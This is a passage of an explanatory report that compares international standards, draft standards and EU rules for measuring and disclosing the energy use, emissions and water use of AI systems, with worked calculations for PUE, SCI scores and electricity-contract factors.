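Conversely, the checklist lacks several things that L.1801 requires or recommends, including the sources of emission factors, allocation rules, separate figures for training and the compliance statement. L.1801 also requires an uncertainty analysis, which estimates how far errors in the data could shift the result, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result changes when an assumption changes, such as the number of requests over which a provider spreads the footprint of training.

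Clause 8.3 covers what people do with the system's output, which the checklist's items and the LCA clauses leave out. It uses L.1480, a separate ITU method for the effects of ICT on other sectors' greenhouse gas emissions. The assessor identifies a user, observes how that user worked before adopting AI, and draws a tree of consequences. In the example, a company's programmers start to use AI. Second-order effects include fewer or different questions on programming forums and changes in how long testing takes. Higher-order effects include products that the company could not have built before. The assessor has to explain why the observations are not cherry-picked. This is a much larger study than a report on energy per request, and a reporter who has not done it should not claim that the AI system saves emissions overall.

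### ITU's follow-up work and early use

The study group approved several related projects at the meeting where it gave consent to L.1801, according to ITU's *Highlights of SG5 meeting results* (2025). One is a supplement with worked examples, which would help most where L.1801 is vague. The supplement was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Nokia submitted a *Draft baseline proposal for ITU-T L.Sup.ExamplesAI* (2026) in May, and ITU's *Temporary Documents* (2026) still list a draft baseline proposal on 16 June.

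ITU (2025) also has a project on scoring AI systems by environmental impact. Scoring requires the same test conditions for every system. AI Energy Score sets such conditions, though its batch size of 1 is unrealistic, while L.1801 lets the assessor choose them. Scores based directly on L.1801 reports would therefore reflect the assessors' choices as well as differences between the systems.

L.1801 excludes national and global totals. ITU plans to cover these, along with city totals, in its guidelines L.AggregatedAI (2025), which have a target date of November 2026. Adding up company reports would not give an accurate total for a country, because companies choose different boundaries and some count the same training run or the same electricity.

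Two projects come closer to the checklist's token counts and operating conditions. One, approved in November 2025, covers energy-efficiency metrics for large models and how to measure them. The other is ITU's *Token-Based Evaluation Framework for Energy and Carbon Efficiency of AI Inference* (2026), which China Telecom, Huawei and China Information Communication Technologies Group support. It is meant to define how to classify and count input and output tokens, set indicators such as energy per token, and give reporting principles for different hardware and deployment configurations. ITU registered it in July 2026 with a target date of December 2028. Its summary does not mention thinking or cached tokens. Another ITU study group has drafted a technical report, *Power Efficiency metrics and Evaluation Requirements for Foundation Model Training and Inference* (2025).

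There is little evidence so far that anyone uses L.1801. The eight supporting members that ITU lists for it are mostly telecommunications companies and equipment makers, plus the State Grid Corporation of China, the government of Colombia and the French regulator ARCEP. In May 2026, three months after L.1801 was approved, Úbeda, an adviser to the study group, called for early implementers to test the method and help build "the first global evidence base" in the presentation *Measuring the environmental footprint of ICTs* (Úbeda, 2026). Úbeda suggests that developers, users, companies, public bodies and regulators could use the method, and offers those who try it a chance to shape the next steps up to 2027.

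## Checking the report against the ISO/IEC documents

No ISO or ISO/IEC document sets requirements for reporting the footprint of an AI system. L.1801 therefore remains the standard to name in a compliance statement, while the ISO and ISO/IEC documents supply definitions, formulas and metrics for parts of the report. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) includes a map of standards that experts from ISO, ITU and the engineering association IEEE helped draw up. The map lists only one ISO/IEC document under methods for assessing AI, the Technical Report TR 20226. Most of the other ISO and ISO/IEC documents that a reporter needs cover data centres, software, products in general or company management.

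### TR 20226: aspects and metrics

SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, prepared TR 20226, *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems*, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025. It groups the aspects under seven headings: energy, geography, water, cooling, carbon footprint, consumption patterns (including rebound effects) and waste. Geography includes the transport, handling and storage of energy sources, so an emission factor that covers only the power station leaves out part of it. The scope excludes any benefits of AI for the environment.

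Clause 11 lists 30 potential metrics in four groups. Eleven concern the equipment and the data centre, such as GPU energy, PUE and WUE. Fourteen concern the supply chain, including light pollution and effects on the local community. Four concern carbon, including operational and embodied emissions. Only one, the energy-precision ratio, concerns the AI life cycle. In the research literature, a metric with the same name and symbol is the energy per item multiplied by the error rate raised to a chosen power.

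The power applied to the error rate can decide which model looks better. Suppose model A uses 2 J per item and gets 10 per cent wrong, while model B uses 1 J and gets 15 per cent wrong, and a lower score is better. With a power of 1, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.15, so B ranks first. With a power of 2, A scores 0.020 and B scores 0.0225, so A ranks first. A reporter who uses such a ratio has to state the power, and should also give the energy and the error rate.

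None of the headings for these metrics mentions tokens, prompts or requests. TR 20226 is more useful for finding omissions than for filling in the first two items of the checklist.

A Technical Report contains no requirements, so it is meaningless to say that a footprint "complies with TR 20226". The mistake is easy to make because ISO's catalogue entry for TR 20226 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives its status as "International Standard published", the catalogue's label for that stage, although the entry also lists it as a Technical Report. A reporter can instead write "the metrics are those named in clauses 11.2.3 to 11.2.9 of TR 20226", which a reader can check.

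### The Software Carbon Intensity formula

ISO/IEC 21031:2024 is a full International Standard with a formula, and it applies to any software, so it also covers AI services. The Linux Foundation wrote it as version 1.0 of the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification. ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology then adopted it through a procedure for specifications that another body has already written. The text is short: ISO/IEC's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024) has nine pages. The formula is:

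SCI = (E × I + M) per R

- **E** is the energy the software uses, in kilowatt-hours. It should include hardware that the operator has reserved but is not using, and cooling and power losses if the software runs in a data centre.
- **I** is the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies the electricity, in grams per kilowatt-hour.
- **M** is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, in grams.
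- **R** is the functional unit, such as one request.

The share of hardware emissions has its own formula:

M = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ expected lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Suppose a server with eight GPUs has embodied emissions of 3,500 kg and will stay installed for four years, or 35,040 hours. That is about 100 g per hour. A service that reserves four of the eight GPUs for one hour is assigned half of that, so M is 50 g. If the service uses 3 kWh in that hour, including cooling, on a grid at 400 g/kWh, its electricity emits 1,200 g. Over 10,000 requests, the score is (1,200 + 50) ÷ 10,000 = 0.125 g per request.

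On a GPU server, M depends heavily on which resource is used to calculate the service's share. The current free version of the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* suggests using the share of virtual processor cores for cloud services. If the service in the example reserved 32 of the server's 256 cores along with its four GPUs, a share by cores would give an M of 12.5 g instead of 50 g. Most of an AI server's embodied emissions probably come from its GPUs and their memory, so the share of GPUs is the better measure.

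The SCI formula can also leave some hardware emissions unassigned. It divides by the whole time the server is installed but assigns only the hours that someone reserves. If customers reserve the server for 60 per cent of its life, 40 per cent of the embodied emissions (1,400 kg in the example) appear in no one's score. Under L.1801, the users share the full impact. A provider that reserves its machines for one service around the clock gets the same share under both rules. Other providers should divide by the hours in use and say so, because the result will be higher than the SCI formula gives.

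The boundary shall include all supporting systems that contribute significantly to the software's operation. The Green Software Foundation lists storage, networking, idle machines, user devices and the training of machine-learning models as possible examples. Reporters who leave training out of a score should therefore show that its share per request is small.

Its suggested functional units include a request, a user, a machine and a minute, but not a token. A machine or a minute would be a poor choice for an AI service, because the score per minute stays the same even if new software lets a server answer twice as many requests with the same power. The reporter can choose a different unit, such as one request with stated token counts, which also fits L.1801.

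An SCI score is a rate and covers only carbon, so a report still needs separate lines for water and for total energy.

### PUE, WUE and the other data centre indicators

ISO/IEC 30134 is a series of standards on performance indicators for data centres. Part 2 defines PUE and part 9 defines WUE, both as yearly figures. Part 2 uses "interim PUE" for a figure measured over a shorter period and "designed PUE" for a forecast based on the building's design. A reporter who measured PUE on a single afternoon should therefore call it an interim PUE.

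Part 2 also defines three categories of PUE, depending on where the operator measures the computing energy. Category 1 measures it at the output of the uninterruptible power supply (the battery system that bridges power cuts), category 2 at the units that distribute power to the racks, and category 3 at the equipment itself. If a site uses 1,200 kWh in total and the meters at these three points read 1,030, 1,010 and 1,000 kWh, its PUE is 1.17 in category 1, 1.19 in category 2 and 1.20 in category 3. A reporter who meters a server at the plug and multiplies by the category 1 figure omits the energy lost between the power supply and the server, about 3 per cent in this example.

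Part 8 defines carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) as the emissions from the data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. For a site that takes all its power from the grid, CUE is PUE multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity. At a PUE of 1.2 and a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, CUE is 480 g/kWh. A request that uses 0.25 Wh of computing energy, or 0.3 Wh with the overhead, emits 0.25 × 480 ÷ 1,000 = 0.12 g. Multiplying 0.3 Wh by the CUE counts the overhead twice and gives 0.144 g.

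Part 5 of the series doesn't help with operating conditions, because it measures server utilisation by how busy the central processors are. A server whose GPUs are fully loaded can have a nearly idle central processor, and the indicator would then rate it as barely used.

### Vocabulary and life cycle

L.1801 takes many of its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI. That standard's 2022 edition appeared before ChatGPT, so ITU had to take the definitions of token, foundation model and generative AI from a draft amendment. The amendment defines a token as a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful". But many tokens are word fragments with no meaning of their own, and the definition does not specify whether to count cached or hidden thinking tokens.

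"Inference" is harder to use because ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", which fits logic programs better than energy measurement. A report can cite the standard for the general sense and add a working definition, such as "all computation between the arrival of a request and the last token of the answer, including the router and the safety filter".

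ISO/IEC 5338 describes the eight life cycle stages that L.1801 maps onto an LCA. Training and inference are processes within these stages rather than stages themselves, and training can occur in more than one. The stage affects how some energy use is classified. Test runs before release fall under verification and validation, which L.1801 counts as production. L.1801 suggests collecting data on public benchmark leaderboards under deployment, which it counts as use. The same benchmark can therefore add to embodied emissions when a developer runs it before release and to operational emissions when the model goes on a leaderboard.

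ISO/IEC 5338 also covers data, from acquisition and preparation to storage, updating, archiving and deletion. This list is a good way to check a report's boundary, because a report that covers the training run may well omit the footprint of storing years of conversation logs.

Hardware has its own life cycle, which the Coalition for Sustainable AI lists alongside the model's. A server may run for six years and serve several models, each for a year or so. When a provider retires one model, the server runs another, so only a share of the server's disposal belongs in the retired model's footprint.

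### LCA and product carbon footprints

ISO 14040 sets out the principles of LCA, and ISO 14044 sets out the detailed requirements. Both divide an LCA into four phases: defining the goal and scope, collecting the data, assessing the impacts and interpreting the results. These phases are steps in the assessment, whereas the LCA stages in L.1801 are stages in the product's life, from raw materials to end-of-life treatment.

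People preparing a report will mostly encounter these two standards through L.1410 and L.1801, which build on them. The two standards matter directly when a company publicly claims that its model is better for the environment than a competitor's. ISO 14044 then requires a critical review by a panel of at least three people and a sufficiently comprehensive set of impact categories. A study that covers only carbon can comply with L.1801, but under ISO 14044 it cannot support a general claim that one model is better for the environment than another.

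ISO 14067 covers the carbon footprint of products. It permits a partial footprint, which covers only some life cycle stages and can be reported per declared unit, a stated quantity of the product. Most published AI figures are closer to a partial footprint than to a full one. "0.12 g per 1,000 generated tokens, inference only" would be a partial footprint with a declared unit if the rest of the study followed the standard.

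ISO 14067 also accepts emission factors from electricity contracts if they meet certain conditions, for example that nobody else claims the same electricity. It does not let a company subtract carbon offsets. This puts it closer to L.1801 than to ISO/IEC 21031, so standards in ISO's own catalogue also differ on electricity contracts.

### The conflict over electricity contracts

ISO/IEC 21031 excludes market-based instruments. The ISO/IEC text defines I as "location-based marginal carbon intensity", and its clause on exclusions has a subclause headed "Market-based Measures". The free version lists the excluded instruments as carbon offsets and credits, power purchase agreements, renewable energy credits and other certificates for electricity. A provider can lower its score by using less energy or hardware, or by moving work to a place or time with cleaner electricity, but not by signing a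 contract to buy wind power.

L.1801 states the opposite preference, and a note repeats it for life cycle stages that use a lot of energy. The reporter has to document and justify the choice.

L.1801's preference is a recommendation, so a report with only a location-based figure can still comply if it explains why. The Green Software Foundation's rule is stricter. It uses "shall" for the grid factor, so a market-based figure cannot be an SCI score. A single location-based figure with an explanation would therefore satisfy both documents, but readers still need both kinds of figure.

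The free version of the specification is no longer the same as the ISO edition. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Software Carbon Intensity Specification* shows that version 1.1 replaced "location-based marginal" with "region-specific" carbon intensity and now allows an average or a marginal factor. The release notes call the changes editorial, which understates them. On the grid with 80 per cent hydro and nuclear power described earlier, the average factor was 90 g/kWh and the marginal one 450, so the choice changes the electricity part of the score fivefold. The notes do not mention the exclusions, so the ban on market-based measures is presumably the same in both versions. Someone who uses the free text and an average factor should cite version 1.1, not ISO/IEC 21031:2024.

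L.1801 describes location-based data as an average for the grid, so a marginal factor does not meet its definition. A report that follows both documents to the letter needs three carbon figures. Take a request that uses 0.3 Wh, plus 0.06 Wh as its share of training on the same grid, and 0.008 g for hardware. The provider's contracts give 100 g/kWh, the grid average is 400 and the marginal factor is 600:

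| Label in the report | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Electricity (g) | Hardware (g) | Result (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L.1801, market-based | 100 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.044 |
| L.1801, location-based; also SCI version 1.1 | 400 | 0.144 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| SCI, ISO/IEC 21031:2024 | 600 | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.224 |

The largest result is five times the smallest, although the energy is the same in every row. Training accounts for a sixth of the electricity emissions in each row, and L.1801 requires this share to be reported separately.

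The hardware column can be the same in every row only if the boundary is the same and the provider reserves its machines around the clock. The reporter should also check the manufacturer's figure, because the specification bans market-based measures from M as well. If the chip maker used clean electricity contracts to calculate its factory emissions, the reporter needs a location-based figure for the two SCI rows. The reporter should call this column "hardware" rather than "embodied", because "embodied" has a wider meaning in L.1801.

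Sites that generate their own power are also hard to score. The free version prescribes the grid's factor for a system connected to a larger grid, and an appropriate factor for the system itself if it isn't connected. Taken literally, this means a data centre with rooftop solar panels and a grid connection must apply the grid's factor even to the panels' output, though that power never leaves the building. Such a site should report the score with the grid factor for all its electricity, and state the solar share next to it.

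### Management systems and impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops or uses AI. Independent auditors can certify an organisation against it. The standard requires the organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. The guidance on documenting computing resources mentions the environmental impact of making and using the hardware, and the guidance on effects on society mentions natural resources and greenhouse gas emissions.

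None of this requires a measurement, so a certified company may not know how much energy its models use, and a buyer who asks about emissions can't learn them from a 42001 certificate. The standard does give the footprint report an owner inside the company, because someone has to keep the record of computing resources up to date. That record can supply most of item 3 of the checklist.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. The footprint report can be used as evidence in that assessment. For example, a hospital that plans to transcribe 200,000 consultations a year at 5 Wh each can enter 1,000 kWh under environmental effects and cite the footprint report. The assessment needs the yearly total, so the report should include the number of requests.

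### Projects at ISO and IEC

The newest publication is a Technical Specification on efficient training, TS 42112, from June 2026. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026) covers the factors that slow training down or waste resources, and methods to deal with them, such as dividing the work among processors, compressing the data they exchange and recovering from failures. Its contents include no clause on measuring or reporting a footprint. (Clause 8.9, "Environment and infrastructure assessment", presumably concerns the computing environment.)

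It may still help a reporter describe a training run. Large runs fail and restart, losing the work done since the model was last saved. If a run saves the model every three hours and fails 20 times, it loses an average of 90 minutes of work per failure, or about 30 hours in total. A report can state how often the developer saved the model and how many hours of work the developer had to repeat. However, faster training does not always use less energy, since a developer can halve the time by using more than twice as many processors.

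TS 42111, the guidance on lightweight AI systems, is less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on lightweight AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period has closed. It will cover building and deploying systems that need few resources, but not training efficiency. Work began in August 2024, according to *Guidance on lightweight AI systems*, the project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Hybrid AI inference framework for AI systems* (TS 25258) is at the same stage. The Coalition for Sustainable AI expected both in 2027 and listed TS 20125, on ecodesign practices for digital services, for 2026, but it warns that the dates are very uncertain.

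Outside SC 42, the subcommittee for data centres has registered a project for another Technical Report, ISO/IEC TR 25953, *AI and sustainable provisioning of IT and data centres*.

SC 42 does not appear to have a project for measuring or reporting an AI system's footprint. The coalition's calendar from February 2026 lists none, though it may not be complete. The proposals that ISO (2026) listed as at or just past the ballot stage in August include AI for tourism and AI for space systems, but none on AI's energy use or emissions. One month's list is weak evidence, and a proposal could appear at any time. But a project on the 36-month timetable that ISO gives most new standards would not finish before late 2029, so reporters should not wait for it. Outside ISO, the Green Software Foundation has already ratified *SCI for AI*, an extension of its SCI formula.

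### The seven items against the ISO and ISO/IEC documents

| Checklist item | Closest documents | What they provide | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and modality | ISO 14040 and 14044; 21031 | Functional unit | No units for AI tasks, and no measure of answer quality |
| 2. Token counts | 22989, draft amendment | A definition of "token" | **No rule for counting prompt, cached, generated or thinking tokens** |
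| 3. Hardware | 42001; 21031 | A record of computing resources; the formula for embodied emissions | No list of fields such as chip model, number or memory |
| 4. Operating conditions | 21031; 30134 | Energy of reserved machines; PUE | **Nothing on batch size, precision, latency or GPU utilisation** |
| 5. Measurement tools | 21031; 30134-2 | Disclosure of the method; metering points for PUE | **Nothing on sensors, sampling or tool versions** |
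| 6. System boundary | ISO 14044; 21031; 5338 | Rules for setting a boundary; life cycle stages | No boundary specific to AI |
| 7. Units | 21031; 30134; ISO 14067 | kWh, g/kWh and grams; litres per kWh; CO2-equivalent | No unit for water per request; conflicting rules on electricity contracts |

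## Following the standards in preparation and the demands for disclosure

L.1801 and the ISO/IEC documents have little or nothing on batch size, power sensors and cached tokens. Three documents from other organisations might help fill these gaps. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are drafting one together, and IEEE is drafting another. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, finished the third in December 2025.

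### The European draft

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI is writing the draft European standard prEN 18287. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the European draft to October 2026 and lists a German and English version for November. The draft sets requirements, guidance and metrics for evaluating the environmental impact of AI systems and services from inception to end of life. It also covers how to report and communicate the results, and how to evaluate indirect effects, good or bad.

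The text seems to have become stricter. An earlier scope, in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18287 AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation*, covered principles, a framework and reporting guidelines. The current scope "specifies requirements", so a reporter could eventually claim conformance with the standard, as with L.1801. The earlier scope also included a harmonised calculation method, which the current one does not mention.

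National standards bodies still have to comment and vote, so the contents can change, and publication in 2026, as foreseen in the Coalition for Sustainable AI's calendar, no longer looks realistic. National members of CEN and CENELEC have to adopt the European Standards the two bodies approve, so this one would have a wider formal reach in Europe than an ITU Recommendation. It would automatically count as proof of compliance with the EU's AI Act only if the European Commission had requested it and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

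### IEEE P7100

IEEE approved project P7100, *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 6 June 2024, and it was still under way in July 2026. The planned standard describes a framework for reporting environmental indicators for training and inference. It would link measurements of computing, such as energy use, to emissions and water consumption, and describe how to separate AI computing from other data centre work.

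The separation is harder than it sounds. Suppose a data centre uses 50 GWh a year: 20 GWh in AI servers, 15 GWh in ordinary servers, 5 GWh in shared storage and networks, and 10 GWh in cooling and power losses. Counting only the AI servers gives 20 GWh. Dividing the shared 15 GWh in proportion to server energy adds 8.6 GWh, which makes 28.6 GWh, or 43 per cent more. A national statistic on AI's electricity use could move by that much on the choice of rule alone. (A separate IEEE project, P3584, concerns carbon from model training.)

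### Software Carbon Intensity for AI

The Green Software Foundation's extension of its SCI formula leaves the formula unchanged but gives model builders and model users separate scores. According to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, more than 20 member organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Siemens, took part in the workshops behind the extension.

| | Provider score | Consumer score |
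|---|---|---|
| Covers | Scoping, data collection and cleaning, synthetic data, training, evaluation, optimisation, integration, retirement | Inference, scaling, monitoring, storage, the user interface, connections to tools |
| Unit | Arithmetic operation (FLOP), training token or parameter | Token, image, second of video, agent workflow, page, second of audio |

Under the split, a provider divides training emissions by parameters or training tokens. It therefore doesn't have to forecast how many requests the model will answer, a guess that caused problems in the earlier calculations. However, the two scores can't be added together. A buyer who learns that a model emitted 0.9 mg per parameter in training and emits 0.2 mg per token in use still needs the training total and the number of requests, as before, to work out how much of an answer's emissions come from training.

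The choice among the three provider units also affects the score. Suppose half of a developer's training emissions came from failed runs. Counting those runs doubles the score per parameter but hardly changes the score per FLOP, because they add operations as well as emissions. Dividing by parameters also gives a larger model a better score for the same emissions. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scores ten times better when its emissions are divided by total parameters instead of active ones. Under the specification, providers are to distinguish the two counts, so a report should show both.

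On the consumer side, seconds of audio are a better unit than the bytes in L.1801's example. Seconds of video are less satisfactory because video can have any resolution. The token unit, described as "token processed", does not distinguish prompt tokens from generated tokens. If a request with 300 prompt and 300 generated tokens emits 0.12 g, it scores 0.2 mg per token. If 5,400 more prompt tokens raise its emissions to 0.13 g, the score falls to 0.022 mg per token, about a ninth as much, although the answer is the same length and total emissions are higher.

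For agents the unit is one execution of a workflow, which may fail, so the report needs the success rate as well.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists several limits of its method. Hardware data are often missing, companies calculate their own scores without independent checks, and the units may still change. It also calls the method "ISO-standardized", which is true of the base formula, ISO/IEC 21031, but not of the AI extension. The foundation had planned to submit the extension to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, but in the summer its *SCI for AI Bootcamp* gave the submission date as "later this year".

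The bootcamp was a 12-week trial in which Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens each applied the specification to one of their own AI systems. One team's software ran on another company's hardware. The team knew how much data moved through the system but not how much power the hardware drew, and it wasn't clear which company should supply the figure. This problem will probably be common, because few firms that use AI own the servers it runs on.

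### The joint map of standards

Many bodies are writing on the same subject, so the French environment ministry has led an effort to keep their documents from contradicting each other. It began on 10 October 2024 at UNESCO's headquarters with experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE, in partnership with UNESCO and the OECD. The group published a joint map for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and updated it for the Delhi summit in February 2026.

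The Coalition for Sustainable AI proposes a core set of indicators: greenhouse gases in kilograms of CO2-equivalent, energy in kilowatt-hours or megajoules, water both consumed and withdrawn, and raw materials in kilograms. Asking for both water figures avoids confusion about which one is meant. Kilograms of raw material are a cruder measure than antimony-equivalent, since a kilogram of steel counts the same as a kilogram of a scarce metal. Under the map, assessments may start with greenhouse gases alone, because energy data are easier to get, and add the other indicators later.

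It also distinguishes two kinds of report for different readers. One gives totals, such as emissions per year, that a company can add to its corporate accounts. The other gives the impact per unit of work, such as a token or an image of a specified size, so that users can choose between systems and include their use in their own accounts.

Suppose a service answers 10 billion requests a year at 0.12 g each, and its provider trained a new model that year using 1,000 MWh at 400 g/kWh. The yearly report would show 1,200 tonnes for inference and 400 for training. A customer with 2 million requests would calculate a footprint of 0.24 tonnes from the per-request report. Both reports are needed because the customer can't work out its share from the yearly total alone, and the per-request figure leaves out training.

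A few of the map's positions go beyond L.1801 or make it more precise. An assessment of training should consider the "genealogy" of the model, meaning the earlier models used to pre-train, fine-tune or distil it. Assessors should describe indirect effects separately from direct ones, at least in words, and justify leaving out numbers. Where AI shares equipment with other work, they have to count the impact of the shared part and document their assumptions.

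This coordination depends on goodwill, because the contributors want to minimise overlap "as much as possible" but have no power to settle disputes. The map lists L.1801 and ISO/IEC 21031 without resolving their conflict over electricity contracts. It omits the Green Software Foundation's AI extension, although the foundation had ratified it two months earlier. Some coordination happens through people who work on more than one effort. Arti Garg, who chairs the IEEE group, contributed to the 2026 map, and Jacques Kluska of Schneider Electric worked on the 2025 map and later took part in the foundation's trial.

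### What EU law requires

Providers can ignore a voluntary standard, but the AI Act requires those that offer general-purpose models in the EU to include each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in its technical documentation. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider that doesn't know the consumption can estimate it from the computing resources used.

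Such an estimate can vary widely. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If each chip completes 400 trillion operations a second and draws 700 W, a run of 10^25 operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours and 4.9 GWh. Adding the rest of the server and the building with Bahi's factor of 1.72 gives 8.4 GWh. At 200 trillion operations a second, both energy figures double. The Act doesn't say which boundary or speed to use, so a provider could defend anything from 4.9 to 16.7 GWh.

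The European Commission (2025) has published a voluntary code of practice to help providers meet these duties, and its transparency chapter includes a form for the documentation. According to the Green Software Foundation, the form covers energy for training and, where applicable, inference, but a provider can be excused from filling in the energy field if it lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier. The bootcamp team had the same difficulty.

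The AI Office (the Commission's unit for enforcing the Act) and the national authorities can obtain the figures, but the public doesn't see them. Firms that build products on a model receive a different set of documentation, which doesn't have to include energy. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. Anyone can measure the inference energy of an open model, but only its developer knows how much energy its training used.

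The EU requires providers to keep their documentation up to date, so the foundation understates the duty when it describes it as a one-time task. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, by which time many of those models will have left service.

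The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley summarises the changes as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices, and clarifications and simplifications. The main high-risk deadlines moved to December 2027 and August 2028. These postponements don't delay the energy duty for general-purpose models, which was already in force.

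Providers still lack a measurement method. Article 53(5) of the Act lets the Commission set one through a delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) so that documentation becomes comparable and verifiable. In November 2024 a Commission official said that this could happen once a methodology existed (Euronews, 2024). *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Spencer Jones, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. That consultation has since closed, and its results feed a study that may also lead to an energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for a label.

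The Act also provides for standards on energy efficiency. The French regulator Arcep (2025) suggested that these include a common framework for measuring environmental impact. The Commission has to report on progress by August 2028 and may then propose binding measures.

### Data centre reporting

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers buildings rather than models. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to publish information on energy performance and sustainability each year, except where it is a trade secret. The European Commission (2026) restates these duties in its draft rules for rating data centres and says that an EU database holds the information in aggregated form.

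These reports can supply a site's PUE or WUE if the operator publishes it, but not the energy used to generate an answer. A site that reports 300 GWh and a PUE of 1.2 used 250 GWh for computing, but the report doesn't divide this among chatbots, video streaming and payroll. A policy brief by the Observatory on the Environmental Footprint of AI also criticises companies' limits on access to the data.

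Elsewhere, few jurisdictions require detailed reporting of energy or water use for individual models, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). In the United States, a 2024 bill called the AI Environmental Impacts Act would have created a voluntary reporting system. The Green Software Foundation endorsed the bill, but Congress did not pass it.

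### The UN initiative and the Antalya pledge

On 23 June 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched the voluntary AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week. He asked every major AI company to measure and publish its systems' carbon, water and land footprints, and to power all its data centres with renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations, *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*).

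The list doesn't include energy, so a company that buys enough renewable energy certificates could report near-zero market-based carbon emissions without disclosing how much electricity it uses.

Neither the checklist nor the map's list of indicators includes land. It makes more sense to report land as a total than per request. A 40-hectare site that handles 10 billion requests a year occupies 0.4 square centimetres for a year per request. That figure means little to anyone, but people who live nearby will understand 40 hectares.

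Guterres repeated the call in July. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta hold roughly two thirds of the power capacity in one ranking of the 15 largest data centre companies. Disclosure by these four firms alone would therefore cover a large part of the industry.

The governments' version came on 16 November 2026, when ITU and the presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference in Türkiye, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge. Companies, cities and research institutions can sign too. In the press release, ITU (2026) says that signatories "commit to measurable actions" and that yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* itself is weaker, because its objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive, create no new obligations", and depend on national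 circumstances, including national law on disclosure.

An annex offers countries further optional commitments. Under A1, a country would "progressively request" that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data, using recognised international standards. Under A2, it would start a public inventory of the energy use and emissions of its ICT sector, with the goal of adding AI. A1 is milder than option B1, under which countries would "progressively require" low-emission energy. Still, the pledge cites L.1801 by number. A country that chooses A1 and writes the request into its procurement rules could make the Recommendation a contract condition for its suppliers.

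### The arguments over compulsory disclosure

The Coalition for Sustainable AI expects that industry reluctance, difficulty collecting data, cost and weak enforcement may keep published standards from being used.

Commercial secrecy is the companies' most serious reason for not disclosing, because energy per answer reveals something about cost per answer. EU law handles this by showing the figures only to authorities. This protects the provider and lets regulators ask questions, but it doesn't help buyers compare services. Publishing averages for a group of providers is only a partial solution, because in a group of two, each provider can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. Ranges, such as the batch size bands suggested earlier, reveal less and still let buyers see large differences.

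The difficulty of measurement is a poor reason for the largest companies not to disclose, because they run their own data centres and can meter them, as Google did when it metered its fleet and published the result. It is a good reason for a start-up that rents its machines and cannot measure their energy use unless the cloud company shares the readings. If only model providers have to report, smaller firms will therefore submit estimates and blank fields. Requiring cloud companies to tell each customer how much energy it used would help more than a stricter form, but neither the AI Act's documentation rules nor the data centre rules do this.

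Some firms would rather wait for an official method, since a company that adopts a method now may have to change it later. The Green Software Foundation considers this reasonable. But the map's contributors also say that the lack of shared data makes methods hard to test, so an official method will take longer to arrive if everyone waits for it. Meter readings, token logs and dates will stay useful under any later rule, because a new method would mostly change the calculations applied to them.

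There is also disagreement about what to make compulsory. The Green Software Foundation criticises the AI Act for requiring disclosure of energy use but not carbon emissions. In its example, training that uses 1,000 MWh emits 20 tonnes in Sweden, 350 in Germany and 700 in Poland, but the disclosure under the Act would be the same in all three. The same document also gives three arguments for the Act's approach: energy is easier to measure and check, comparisons across borders don't depend on a choice of emission factor, and saving energy has value on any grid.

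Energy seems a better legal minimum than emissions, provided that the location is also disclosed. If a run is known to have used 1,000 MWh in Poland, readers can calculate emissions of 700 tonnes, or recalculate with a newer emission factor. From a figure of 20 tonnes alone, they can't tell whether the run was in Sweden, or in Poland with a contract for wind power.

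## Filling in a report and judging a published figure

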